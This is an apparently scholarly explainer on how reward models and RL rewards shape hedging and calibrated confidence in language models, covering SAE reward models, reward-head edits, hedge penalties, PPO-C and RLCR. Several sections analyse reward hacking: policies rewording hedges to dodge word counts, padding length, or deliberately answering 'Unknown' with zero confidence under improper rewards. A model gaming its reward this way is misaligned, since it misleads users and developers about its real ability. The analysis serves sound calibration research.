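A single direction for hedging treats a blanket disclaimer and a precise warning alike, to the extent that both shift the hidden state along it. One way around this is to build the reward from many narrower features. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, designed a reward model called SARM that does so. A sparse autoencoder converts the hidden state into a long list of feature strengths $z_i$, nearly all of them zero for any one answer. The reward is then

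$$r = \sum_i w_i z_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of feature $i$.

They trained the autoencoder on about a billion tokens of ordinary web text, using hidden states from the middle layer of Llama-3 models. It has 16 times as many features as the hidden state has dimensions, so the 8-billion-parameter version has 65,536 features, with at most 192 active at once. They then discarded the later layers and trained the rest of the reward model on preference pairs as usual, keeping the autoencoder fixed. GPT-4o described the features from texts that activated them. One feature with a small positive weight, for example, responds to calculations and programming.

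Halving the weight $w_i$ of feature $i$ halves the feature's contribution to the score, just as setting $\alpha = 0.5$ does for a direction. But changing $w_i$ affects only answers in which feature $i$ is active, whereas subtracting a direction changes the score of any answer whose hidden state has some component along it, even if the answer contains no hedge.

This could allow a developer to treat different kinds of hedges differently. If the autoencoder had found one feature for general disclaimers and another for naming a missing fact, the developer could keep penalizing the first and start rewarding the second. This would work only if such features exist and GPT-4o had described them correctly. Zhang and colleagues tested the adjustment on features related to safety, and the scores of the targeted answers shifted as intended while other scores hardly changed. This result supports the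 general method, but they didn't measure its effect on hedging or confidence.

### Choosing edits for each dataset

BiasReducer, the editing method of Liu and colleagues, does include hedging and confidence. They are two of seven attributes, along with length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, and sycophancy. The method changes only the reward head:

$$w_a(\lambda) = w - \lambda\,\frac{w^\top C_a}{C_a^\top C_a}\,C_a.$$

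Here $a$ is an attribute, $C_a$ is the direction the method associates with it, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the edit. If $p$ is $C_a$ scaled to length one, the edit gives the same scores as removing $p$ from the hidden state with $\alpha = \lambda$. The methods differ in how they find the direction and choose the strength.

Fein and colleagues found their direction by adding a phrase to fixed answers. Liu and colleagues first trained a sparse autoencoder with one coordinate reserved for each attribute. They trained most of these coordinates on both measurements of ordinary text and deliberate rewrites, such as more and less confident versions of the same answer, but they trained the hedging coordinate on the measurements alone. They then set $C_a$ to the covariance between the hidden state and the attribute's coordinate across ordinary answers, which captures how the hidden state tends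 to change as the attribute becomes stronger.

When the researchers used the autoencoder's own direction for each attribute instead of the covariance, the average gain on their three benchmarks fell from 6–16 percentage points to about half a point. Evidently, an attribute does not always affect the reward through the direction that identifies it in the text.

Using ordinary answers can overcorrect for hedging, however. At $\lambda = 1$, the edited reward has no linear relationship with the attribute's coordinate, but an unbiased reward should have one if hedged answers really are worse. Suppose 70% of plain answers and 50% of hedged answers are right, and the reward is one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong one. Plain answers average 0.7 and hedged ones 0.5, even though the reward doesn't depend on wording. Making the averages equal would require a bonus of 0.2 points for hedging.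 The paired answers that Fein and colleagues used avoid this problem because both versions are equally correct.

Liu and colleagues limit such damage by testing strengths from 0.125 to 2 and choosing the one that changes scores most without reducing accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than two points. For a new dataset, they rank the attributes by how strongly the reward varies with each one and how much each edit would change the scores. The full method combines up to four edits and doesn't require data on which answers people preferred in the new dataset.

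Across five reward models, the combined edits raised average accuracy by 8.3 points on RM-Bench-Hard, 18.0 on Arena-StyleConflict and 6.9 on JudgeBiasBench. The first two contain pairs in which style conflicts with quality or with people's preferences. Retraining the same reward models on pairs that differed in the chosen attributes produced smaller gains of 2.0, 4.2 and 3.5 points.

None of these gains is specific to confidence or hedging. JudgeBiasBench tests assertiveness, but Liu and colleagues average those results with results for six other biases. They list the edits that the method selected for a small Skywork model in three cases. The method did not apply the hedging edit in any of them. It applied the confidence edit in two, both times at a strength of 0.25, which removes only a quarter of the reward's linear relationship with confidence. On Arena-StyleConflict, it applied the length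 edit at a strength of 1.5.

Liu and colleagues also trained policies with an edited reward, which Fein and colleagues did not. They ran GRPO on Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using either the original RM-Mistral-7B or the edited version. After 80 rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 graded answers to 100 new prompts.

| Policy and reward | Quality (1–10) | Needlessly verbose (%) | Sycophantic (%) | Average words |
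|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 4.24 | 53 | 6 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B, original reward | 4.29 | 74 | 8 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B, edited reward | 4.53 | 58 | 4 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B before training | 3.85 | 66 | 6 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, original reward | 4.02 | 70 | 11 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, edited reward | 4.01 | 55 | 3 | 291 |

Editing the reward head can therefore change a policy's writing, at least its verbosity. The differences in sycophancy amount to only a few answers. The grader also checked for unsupported confidence, meaning conclusions more certain than the stated evidence allows, but Liu and colleagues give no figures for it. Those figures would be especially useful because the edited reward led to shorter answers, and Lamparth and colleagues found that penalizing length could make a policy more overconfident.

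### Penalizing hedging words directly

Editing a reward model changes a weight it learned from people's preferences. Developers can also count the hedges in a text and set the weight they carry in the reward. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to write long image captions, does this because its main reward could encourage too much hedging, the opposite of the problem that Fein and colleagues studied.

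The judge in this method compares the policy's caption with a reference caption and lists the differences. It checks each difference against the image and marks any errors in the policy's caption. In one version, the reward is

$$R = 1 - \frac{E}{W D},$$

where $D$ is the number of differences, $E$ adds up the policy's errors weighted by severity, and $W$ is the weight of the most severe kind. If the judge finds ten differences and three of them are severe errors by the policy, the reward is 0.7.

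A policy can reduce its errors by becoming less definite. If it can't tell whether an awning is red or brown, "red" may be wrong, but "red or brown" probably isn't. The judge's instructions deal with some of this by counting a hedge as an error when the image clearly supports a definite claim. The method then multiplies the reward by a further penalty:

$$R \leftarrow R \cdot \exp\bigl(-c\,\max(0,\,n_{\text{amb}} - n_{\text{free}})\bigr).$$

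Here $n_{\text{amb}}$ is the number of phrases such as "possibly", "might be" or "A or B" in the caption, and $n_{\text{free}}$ is the number that a caption of that length may contain without a penalty. The constant $c$ sets the weight of each extra hedge.

Suppose the allowance is one hedge per 90 words. A 200-word caption can then contain two hedges without penalty, so a caption with five has three too many. Suppose also that these hedges conceal two of the three severe errors, giving the caption a reward of 0.9 before the penalty, while a direct caption of the same image gets 0.7.

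| $c$ | Hedged caption | Direct caption | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.70 | Hedged |
| 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.70 | Hedged |
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.70 | Direct |

The two rewards are equal when $c = \ln(0.9/0.7)/3$, or about 0.084. Moving $c$ from 0.05 to 0.1 would therefore reverse which caption training favours, though a developer might consider the change minor. Standard GRPO would also magnify the effect of even a very small $c$ when all the captions for an image are equally accurate.

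### How much doubt a word penalty allows

The constant $c$ also determines how unsure a policy has to be before hedging pays. Suppose that a caption has already used its free hedges, that it would earn 0.8 if one doubtful claim caused no error, and that a severe error would cost 0.1. Let $q$ be the probability that the claim is wrong. Stating it plainly earns $0.8 - 0.1q$ on average. If a hedge always prevents the error, hedging earns $0.8e^{-c}$. Hedging is therefore better when

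$$q > 8\,(1-e^{-c}).$$

With $c = 0.05$, a policy that maximizes its reward hedges when a claim has more than a 39% chance of being wrong. With $c = 0.1$, the threshold is 76%. Under the higher penalty, the policy would state a claim as fact even if it had a 70% chance of being wrong, because the expected penalty for the error is smaller than the penalty for hedging. The reader would get no warning in a case where one would be useful.

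The free allowance reduces this loss but does not make it depend on the evidence. A blurred photograph of a crowded street may justify six hedges and a clear photograph of a cup none, but captions of the same length get the same allowance. The judge's rule against needless hedging is better in this respect because it counts a hedge as an error only when the image leaves no doubt, although this depends on the judge interpreting the image correctly.

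Multiplying the reward also means that hedging lowers the reward more for good captions than for bad ones. With $c = 0.1$, three excess hedges reduce a reward of 0.9 by 0.23, but a reward of 0.3 by only 0.08. A fixed deduction per hedge would avoid this. It could also push a poor caption's reward below zero, which a multiplier can't do.

A policy could avoid the penalty without becoming more certain. It could replace "possibly red" with "reddish", or "might be a café" with "a place that resembles a café", if the list of phrases doesn't include the new wording. When Kim and colleagues blocked words such as "wait" and "maybe" in reasoning traces, the models sometimes used other phrases for the same purpose. Those models weren't rewarded for doing so, whereas reinforcement learning would favour any rewording that the count missed.

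Adding phrases to the list would catch more hedges, but it would also catch more phrases that express no doubt. A caption may quote a sign that reads "Roads might be icy", or describe a notice that bans "food or drink". A simple text search could count both as hedges. The reward would then favor captions that leave out accurate details.

A policy might also exploit the length allowance by keeping its hedges and writing more. With one free hedge per 90 words, a caption with five hedges avoids the penalty completely if it runs to 450 words. The policy might also omit doubtful details, although the judge can count an omission as an error. *ClaimDiff-RL* shows how easily this happens when it trains with a single overall score as a comparison. False claims became less common, but the captions got much shorter and left out more facts.

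### Measuring the effect on direct justification

The results in this section don't show how the share of direct justification changes as the hedging weight varies. Fein and colleagues rescored fixed answers and tested only their length correction in best-of-N selection. Liu and colleagues trained policies but combined several edits and reported no hedge counts. The percentages in the first table are predictions from a formula that assumes training reaches its ideal end point and every hedge lowers the reward by the same amount.

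A direct test would train copies of one policy with the same reward model and prompts, changing only $\alpha$. Values of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 would cover the range from the full penalty to a bonus. Researchers would need to keep the spread of rewards constant relative to $\beta$, since the correction can compress all of a reward model's scores. They would also need more than four runs at each value, because four runs per setting left wide intervals in the length experiment by Lamparth and colleagues.

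The researchers would need to report what share of right answers and what share of wrong answers were stated plainly, to show whether plain statements had become less reliable. For questions without a checkable answer, they could use the earlier comparison between weak and strong evidence.

They would also have to record what replaced the hedges. In the shop example, a policy trained under a heavy penalty might drop "perhaps" from its explanation, switch to a vague one, or offer none. The count of hedging words would fall by the same amount in all three cases, but only in the first would the policy justify the original claim directly.

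## Rewarding stated confidence only when it matches correctness

A fixed hedging weight changes the reward by the same amount whether the answer is right or wrong, so a policy that maximizes its reward will hedge either everything or nothing. The policy's chance of being right affects how much it hedges only if expressing more confidence raises the reward for a right answer and lowers it for a wrong one. Most rewards of this kind use verbalized confidence stated as a number, because a number is easier to score than a phrase such as "I think".

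### Letting the reward model judge the answer

Leng and colleagues found that reward models favour high confidence in both good and bad answers. They propose two corrections, neither of which requires knowing the correct answers.

PPO-M retrains the reward model before reinforcement learning starts. The researchers take pairs of chosen and rejected answers, $y_c$ and $y_r$, and attach a random high confidence $h$ and a random low confidence $l$ to each, which makes four texts. They then minimize

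$$-\log\sigma\bigl(R(y_c,h)-R(y_c,l)\bigr)-\log\sigma\bigl(R(y_r,l)-R(y_r,h)\bigr),$$

averaged over the pairs. This lowers the loss when the reward model scores high confidence above low confidence on chosen answers and does the opposite on rejected ones.

A reward model can't do well on this loss by giving high confidence the same weight in every answer. The best it can do with a fixed weight is to ignore confidence, which gives a loss of 1.39. Adding one point for high confidence to every answer raises the loss to about 1.63. If the model instead adds a point for high confidence on chosen answers and subtracts one on rejected answers, the loss drops to 0.63.

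The loss never compares a chosen answer with a rejected one, so it can't train a reward model to judge quality from scratch. Leng and colleagues therefore applied it to a reward model that was already trained. Afterwards, the model ranked answers that had no confidence scores about as well as before, but it gave rejected answers higher rewards when they stated low confidence than when they stated high confidence.

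PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its score. It removes the confidence number from the answer before scoring, so the reward model's taste for high numbers can't affect the result. Call this score $\hat r$, and let $s$ be the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. The method also keeps a running average $m$ of recent scores, in which each new batch counts for 10%. The reward is

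$$r = \hat r + w\,(\hat r - m)(s-0.5), \qquad w = 2.$$

With a running average of 1.0, an answer that scores above average earns more with high confidence, and one that scores below average earns more with low confidence:

| Reward model's score | Reward at confidence 0.9 | Reward at confidence 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

When $w=2$, the formula simplifies to $r - m = 2s(\hat r - m)$, so stated confidence works like the stake in a bet that the answer is better than average. The drawback is that the reward is linear in $s$, so the best confidence to state is always 0% or 100%. Suppose right answers score 2, wrong ones score 0 and the average is 1. A policy that is right 60% of the time has an expected score of 1.2, and it maximizes its reward by stating 100% confidence rather than 60%.

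Both methods still improved calibration. These are the results for Llama-3-8B when it answered without step-by-step reasoning:

| Training | Maths (GSM8K): ECE | Accuracy (%) | Science (SciQ): ECE | Accuracy (%) | CommonsenseQA: ECE | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 0.88 | 11.0 | 0.07 | 91.1 | 0.17 | 76.4 |
| PPO-M | 0.84 | 11.9 | 0.03 | 89.8 | 0.12 | 77.1 |
| PPO-C | 0.80 | 10.5 | 0.03 | 90.6 | 0.05 | 77.0 |

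Accuracy hardly changed, and scores on two tests of general chat ability stayed close to those of ordinary PPO. But the policies were still far too confident in maths. After PPO-C, for example, the model got about one problem in ten right but stated an average confidence of roughly 91%.

Much of the improvement elsewhere came from lowering confidence on all answers. On CommonsenseQA, the AUROC was 0.58 after both ordinary PPO and PPO-C, so the ratings after PPO-C separated right answers from wrong ones no better than those after ordinary PPO. In a starker example, PPO-M cut Mistral-7B's calibration error on the science questions from 0.10 to 0.01, but the AUROC was only 0.51. The policy had learned roughly how often it was right, but not which of its answers were right.

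Both methods also use the reward model's scores, or the preference labels it was trained on, as a substitute for correctness. If a reward model gives a false answer a high score, PPO-C rewards the policy more for stating it confidently. PPO-C also compares scores across prompts, although Bradley-Terry training only teaches a reward model to rank answers to the same prompt. A score above the running average may therefore mean that the prompt tends to get high scores, not that the answer is good.

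### Scoring confidence against the right answer

When an answer key is available, the reward can use it directly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, presented a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. The policy writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of how uncertain the answer is, and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. Let $z$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

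$$R = z - (q-z)^2.$$

If the model states confidence $q$, a right answer receives a reward of $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one receives $-q^2$. The squared term is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since 1950.

Suppose the policy is right with probability $p$. Its expected reward is

$$p\bigl[1-(1-q)^2\bigr] - (1-p)q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The last form shows both of the reward's effects. The term $(q-p)^2$ is zero only when the stated confidence equals the true probability, so the policy earns the most by stating its confidence honestly. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the policy also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. With honest confidence, an answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.36, and one with a 30% chance has an expected reward of 0.09.

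This reward makes the effect of expressing doubt depend on whether the answer is right, which a fixed weight can't do. Lowering the stated confidence from 0.9 to 0.5 loses 0.24 points when the answer is right and gains 0.56 when it is wrong. The lower confidence therefore earns more on average when the policy is right less than 70% of the time, the midpoint between 0.5 and 0.9. The rewards also follow the ideal order of Fein and colleagues: 0.99 for a confident right answer, 0.75 for an unsure right one, −0.25 for an unsure wrong one, and −0.81 for a confident wrong one.

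It also avoids the problem that small hedging penalties cause in GRPO when every answer to a question is wrong. Each answer then receives a reward of $-q^2$, so the answers with the lowest confidence get the highest advantages.

### What the reward did to calibration

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with no earlier reinforcement fine-tuning, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question comes with several paragraphs, and answering it requires combining facts from two of them. The researchers kept both of these paragraphs for a third of the questions, removed one for another third, and both for the rest, so that the model would often lack the information it needed. They trained one copy of the model with RLCR and another with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then tested both on HotpotQA and on six datasets not used in training.

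| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC | Other datasets: accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR cut the calibration error on HotpotQA to 0.03 but lowered accuracy by about one point. On unfamiliar datasets, models trained with RLCR had less than half the calibration error of models trained with the right-or-wrong reward.

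In this experiment, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the calibration error only on the unfamiliar datasets, although Damani and colleagues write that it hurts calibration. On HotpotQA the error fell because accuracy rose by 23 points. Adding the error to the accuracy, as before, suggests that average confidence went from about 93% to nearly 100% on both kinds of test, which is consistent with the AUROC of 0.50. The model wasn't asked for a confidence number during the right-or-wrong training run, so the reward can't have favoured high numbers directly, and the extra confidence must have been a side effect.

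Training on maths problems produced a similar pattern. Accuracy on maths rose from 56% to about 73% with both rewards. The calibration error fell from 0.39 to 0.26 with the right-or-wrong reward and to 0.10 with RLCR. On other subjects, the right-or-wrong reward raised the error slightly, from 0.45 to 0.49, but RLCR lowered it to 0.25.

Most of the benefit came from the reward rather than from asking the policy to analyse its uncertainty. When the researchers added this analysis to the policy trained with the right-or-wrong reward, its error on HotpotQA only fell from 0.37 to 0.34. When they removed the analysis from the RLCR policy, its error rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and its answers used less than half as many tokens.

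A separate model can also supply the confidence. Damani and colleagues trained a second 7-billion-parameter model to predict whether answers from the policy trained with a right-or-wrong reward were correct. On maths, this model matched RLCR's calibration error and was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 against RLCR's 0.67. It did worse than RLCR on unfamiliar subjects, and using it requires two large models.

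RLCR's confidence is still unreliable outside its training data. An error of 0.21 is large, and the policy's confidence levels were sometimes inconsistent with each other. When the researchers asked the same question several times and got different answers, the confidence in those answers should have added up to at most 100%, because only one could be right. The totals clustered around 100% on HotpotQA but often exceeded it on other datasets.

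### Rewards that a policy can game

RLCR needs its correctness term because a reward of only $-(q-z)^2$ can favor a wrong answer over one that is probably right. Here $q$ is the stated confidence, and $z$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. When the stated confidence equals the answer's chance $p$ of being correct, the expected reward is $-p(1-p)$. This is −0.24 for an answer with a 60% chance of being right, but zero, the maximum, for an answer that is certain to be wrong and has a stated confidence of zero.

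Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards invite this. They let a right answer with confidence $q$ earn $f(q)$ and a wrong one earn $g(q)$, where $f$ rises with confidence and $g$ falls. Stating the true probability has to maximize $p f(q) + (1-p)g(q)$, which requires

$$\frac{f'(q)}{1-q} = \frac{-g'(q)}{q}$$

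at every confidence level. An honest policy then earns $V(p) = p f(p) + (1-p)g(p)$. Differentiating this and applying the condition leaves $V'(p) = f(p)-g(p)$. Improving an answer therefore raises the expected reward as long as a right answer earns more than a wrong one with the same confidence. Since $f$ rises and $g$ falls, it is enough to check this at the lowest confidence.

RLCR passes, because $f(q)-g(q) = 2q$, which is never negative. Many similar rewards fail. The last column below gives the probability of being right under which a policy earns more by writing a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence:

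| Reward | Right answer | Wrong answer | Gaming pays below |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | $1-(1-q)^2$ | $-q^2$ | Never |
| RLCR with the squared term doubled | $1-2(1-q)^2$ | $-2q^2$ | 50% |
| Logarithmic penalty | $1+\ln q$ | $\ln(1-q)$ | 65% |
| Squared error alone | $-(1-q)^2$ | $-q^2$ | 100% |

Doubling the squared term to emphasize calibration gives an honest policy an expected reward of $p(2p-1)$, which is negative whenever its answer is more likely to be wrong than right.

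To see whether training would find these loopholes, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with each reward. On a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, accuracy by difficulty was:

| Reward | Easy (%) | Medium (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| RLCR | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| RLCR with the squared term doubled | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Logarithmic penalty | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
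| Squared error alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With the squared term doubled, the policy's accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. The policy gave up more often on hard questions, sometimes by answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

The theory doesn't predict when a policy will discover the loophole. The doubled reward reduced accuracy to almost zero on DeepMath, a set of difficult maths problems, but made no real difference on BigMath, even on hard problems that the model solved only a third of the time. This may be because the model solved most of the easy and medium BigMath problems, so it would have lost more reward than it gained by generally giving up. Tan and colleagues leave the question open.

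When both relevant paragraphs are missing, a reader may prefer an "Unknown" with zero confidence to a guess with a 20% chance of being right. What counts as gaming depends on whether the developer wants a best guess or an admission of ignorance, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't settle this.

They do connect the two goals through a quiz proposed by Kalai and colleagues (2026). A right answer earns 1 point, declining to answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. Answering then pays only when the chance of being right is above $t$. With $t=0.5$ a wrong answer costs 1 point, and with $t=0.9$ it costs 9. Stating a confidence of $q$ can be treated as entering every quiz whose threshold is below $q$ and sitting out the rest. If the quizzes have weights $w(t)$, the total payoffs are

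$$f(q) = \int_0^q w(t)\,dt, \qquad g(q) = -\int_0^q w(t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt.$$

Setting $w(t)=2(1-t)$ gives exactly the RLCR reward. RLCR is thus equivalent to a mixture of quizzes in which the lenient ones count most.

### Rewards that lean toward over- or underconfidence

The weights determine whether overstating or understating confidence lowers the expected reward more. Under RLCR, misstating confidence by 20 percentage points lowers it by 0.04 in either direction. If all the quizzes count equally instead, a right answer receives $q$ and a wrong one receives $q+\ln(1-q)$. For a policy that is right 70% of the time, stating 90% then lowers the expected reward by about 0.13, while stating 50% lowers it by only 0.05. Stating 70% still gives the highest expected reward, but a policy that can't judge its chances precisely does better by erring on the low side.

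Tan and colleagues ordered eight rewards by how strongly they penalize overconfidence and tested them on three small models from the Qwen and Gemma families. Models were generally less overconfident when trained with rewards that penalized it more, and the right-or-wrong reward produced the most overconfidence. The exception was a Qwen3 model on DeepMath, where it often broke the required answer format.

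A developer of a medical assistant might reasonably choose a reward that favors caution. But such a reward can slow or disrupt learning even when it can't be gamed in theory. The proofs are about which policy would receive the most reward, and training may not reach that policy. On easy DeepMath problems, Qwen2.5-3B reached 33% accuracy with the equal-weight reward, compared with 53% with the right-or-wrong reward and 51% with RLCR.

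Tan and colleagues used variants of GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, so the results might differ under the standard version.

### Turning numbers into phrases

A calibrated "0.62" is of limited use in a conversation, where people expect words such as "probably". *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage method for turning such numbers into words. Reinforcement learning first trains the policy to attach a confidence number to every sentence. Another language model then rewrites the text with suitable hedges.

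Their target differs from RLCR's. The main reward is for agreement between the stated number and the policy's own consistency. To measure consistency, the researchers sample 20 more answers to the same question and ask a judge whether each one supports the sentence. If 14 support it, 4 contradict it and 2 don't bear on it, the consistency is

$$1 - \frac{4 + 0.5\times 2}{20} = 0.75,$$

so the policy should state a confidence of about 0.75. A policy that gives the same wrong capital every time has a consistency of 1, and this part of the reward favours stating the error with complete confidence. Smaller terms for correctness and for calibration against the facts push the other way.

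The metacognitive feedback in the title is a further adjustment. After each answer, the policy predicts how many of its confidence numbers match its consistency. If $F_{\text{pred}}$ is the predicted share and $F_{\text{true}}$ the share that really falls within 0.1, the method computes

$$Z = 1-(F_{\text{pred}}-F_{\text{true}})^2.$$

When an answer's agreement is above the group average, the method multiplies the agreement part of its advantage by $1+Z$. If three of four sentences match, a prediction of 0.95 gives a multiplier of 1.96, and a poor prediction of 0.25 still gives 1.75. Because the multiplier is usually close to 2, part of its effect may come from giving good agreement more weight.

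Liu and colleagues score agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and a constant or random confidence gets about 0.5. These are averages over ten datasets:

| Model and training | Llama-3.1-8B: agreement | Accuracy (%) | Qwen3-8B: agreement | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, using phrases | 0.60 | 31 | 0.54 | 55 |
| Without metacognitive feedback, using numbers | 0.77 | 40 | 0.51 | 59 |
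| With metacognitive feedback, using numbers | 0.84 | 41 | 0.83 | 57 |
| With metacognitive feedback, rewritten as phrases | 0.82 | 41 | 0.83 | 57 |

The feedback made a large difference for Qwen3-8B and a moderate one for Llama. The reinforcement learning used only 2,000 questions about obscure facts, and the researchers present the results on the other nine datasets as evidence that the skill transfers. But supervised fine-tuning had already trained the policy on about 200 questions from each of the ten datasets, with the measured consistency filled in as the confidence.

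Matching stated confidence to consistency is useful only to the extent that consistency predicts correctness. Liu and colleagues also measured the squared gap between consistency and correctness. For Llama, it was 0.33 originally, 0.20 after training without the feedback and 0.26 after training with it. The feedback therefore made Llama better at reporting its consistency, but left that consistency a poorer guide to correctness than training without the feedback did. For Qwen3-8B, the feedback improved both.

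The rewriting stage seems to lose almost nothing, since agreement is nearly the same for phrases as for numbers. However, the researchers used Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite both to write the hedges and to rate how decisive the results sounded. They reproduced earlier checks that such ratings match people's, but a model may still interpret its own phrasing more accurately than other readers would. In a separate test, people preferred the rewritten text to an earlier method's in at least 95% of comparisons for variety, naturalness, helpfulness and fit to the context. These style judgments don't measure how likely readers thought each claim was.

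Liu and colleagues deliberately kept hedging phrases out of reinforcement learning, so no reward in their method acts on them. They note that reinforcement learning tends to make a policy settle on a few outputs, and their measure of agreement doesn't penalize repetition, so a policy trained on phrases might begin every doubtful sentence with "I think". Keeping the phrases out also lets them adapt the wording to a new audience without retraining the policy.

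### A dictionary of hedges

Rewriting of this kind requires knowing how much confidence a phrase conveys. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, built a lexicon that gives each hedge a range of perceived probabilities instead of a single number. They collected hedges from three recent language models and had another model insert each one into statements that nobody could verify, so that knowledge of the facts wouldn't affect the ratings. Several language models then rated how confident each statement sounded.

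The researchers fitted a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, to the ratings for each hedge. The distribution's mean is the average confidence the hedge conveys, and its width shows how much the ratings vary. Two hedges with distributions Beta(6, 4) and Beta(60, 40) both average 60%, but the typical spread is 15 percentage points for the first and 5 for the second.

The method estimates how confident an answer sounds, then adjusts that estimate using questions with known answers. If answers that sound 90% sure are right only 65% of the time, it moves the estimate's average to about 65% and keeps its spread. It then finds hedges in the lexicon with a similar average and spread, and a language model works them into the answer. Yeh and colleagues report that this reduces calibration error by up to 58% on questions like those used for the adjustment. The method only edits finished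 answers, so it doesn't train the policy.

The lexicon could also supply a reward. A developer could look up the policy's hedge, take its average perceived confidence $\mu$, and use it in the RLCR formula. Readers differ, though, and if their interpretations have a variance of $v$, the expected reward averaged over readers becomes

$$p^2 - (\mu-p)^2 - v.$$

Ambiguity therefore lowers the reward even when the average interpretation is accurate. Suppose the policy is right 60% of the time. The wide hedge above averages exactly 60% but earns about 0.338. A clearer hedge that nearly everyone takes to mean 70% (with a spread of 5 points) earns about 0.348, even though it slightly overstates the policy's chances.

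This calculation's accuracy depends on the lexicon, and the ratings in this one came from language models. Models may agree with each other more than people do, or differ consistently from people. The people Zhou and colleagues tested relied on "I believe it's" much more often than on "I think it's", although the phrases have nearly the same dictionary meaning. A lexicon for a particular audience would need ratings from that audience.

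### From calibrated numbers to calibrated prose

Even perfectly translating each confidence score into words might not produce well-calibrated prose, partly because readers treat unhedged statements much like statements with boosters such as "definitely". If a rewriter leaves a hedge off a sentence with a confidence of 0.75 to make the text flow better, readers are likely to take the sentence as close to certain.

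The conclusion of an argument can be less certain than any of its premises. If an answer rests on three independent premises, each with a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is 73%. A writer could accurately put "very likely" before each premise and still leave the reader too confident in the conclusion. Liu and colleagues score each sentence separately, and RLCR scores only the final answer. Neither approach rewards a policy for keeping its confidence in the conclusion consistent with its confidence in the premises.

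Hedges may also affect the grading. RLCR's tests mostly involve short answers that a program can compare with a key, but longer answers often need an LLM judge. In the EMBER tests, most judges accepted fewer correct answers when the answers were hedged, even when the judges had the reference answer. If such a judge supplied $z$, an honest hedge would lower the policy's chance of earning the point for correctness. Removing the stated confidence before grading, as PPO-C does with its numbers, would avoid this. Phrases are harder to remove, since deleting "perhaps" can change what a sentence claims.

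### When nobody can check the answer

A judge without a reference answer raises a more basic problem. RLCR teaches the policy to predict $z$, so if $z$ comes from a fallible judge, the policy learns to predict how likely the judge is to accept its answer. Suppose the judge accepts every right answer and a fifth of wrong ones. A policy that is right half the time then gets the highest expected reward by stating 60% confidence, because the judge accepts 60% of its answers. Its confidence would look perfectly calibrated if measured with the same judge.

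Many answers also aren't simply right or wrong. An essay can be mostly sound but contain one doubtful claim. Tan and colleagues say their results would have to be extended to cover partial credit. PPO-M and PPO-C can be used on such answers, but they replace correctness with preference, the source of the bias against hedging.

Measuring consistency doesn't require an answer key either, but consistency is a poor test of how much doubt an argument warrants. In the shop example, a policy might give the road closure as the cause in all 20 samples because the prompt mentions no other cause. Its consistency would be perfect, so the reward would favour dropping "perhaps" even though the evidence is weak.

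Developers could still score the parts of such an answer that someone can look up, such as the sales figures. A reward like RLCR's could then teach the policy when to write "it seems that sales dropped" and when to state the drop plainly. The policy would have to learn how much confidence to express in the causal claim from a judge's opinion or from questions with known answers. In tests by Damani and colleagues, calibration carried over only partly even between different kinds of factual and mathematical questions.
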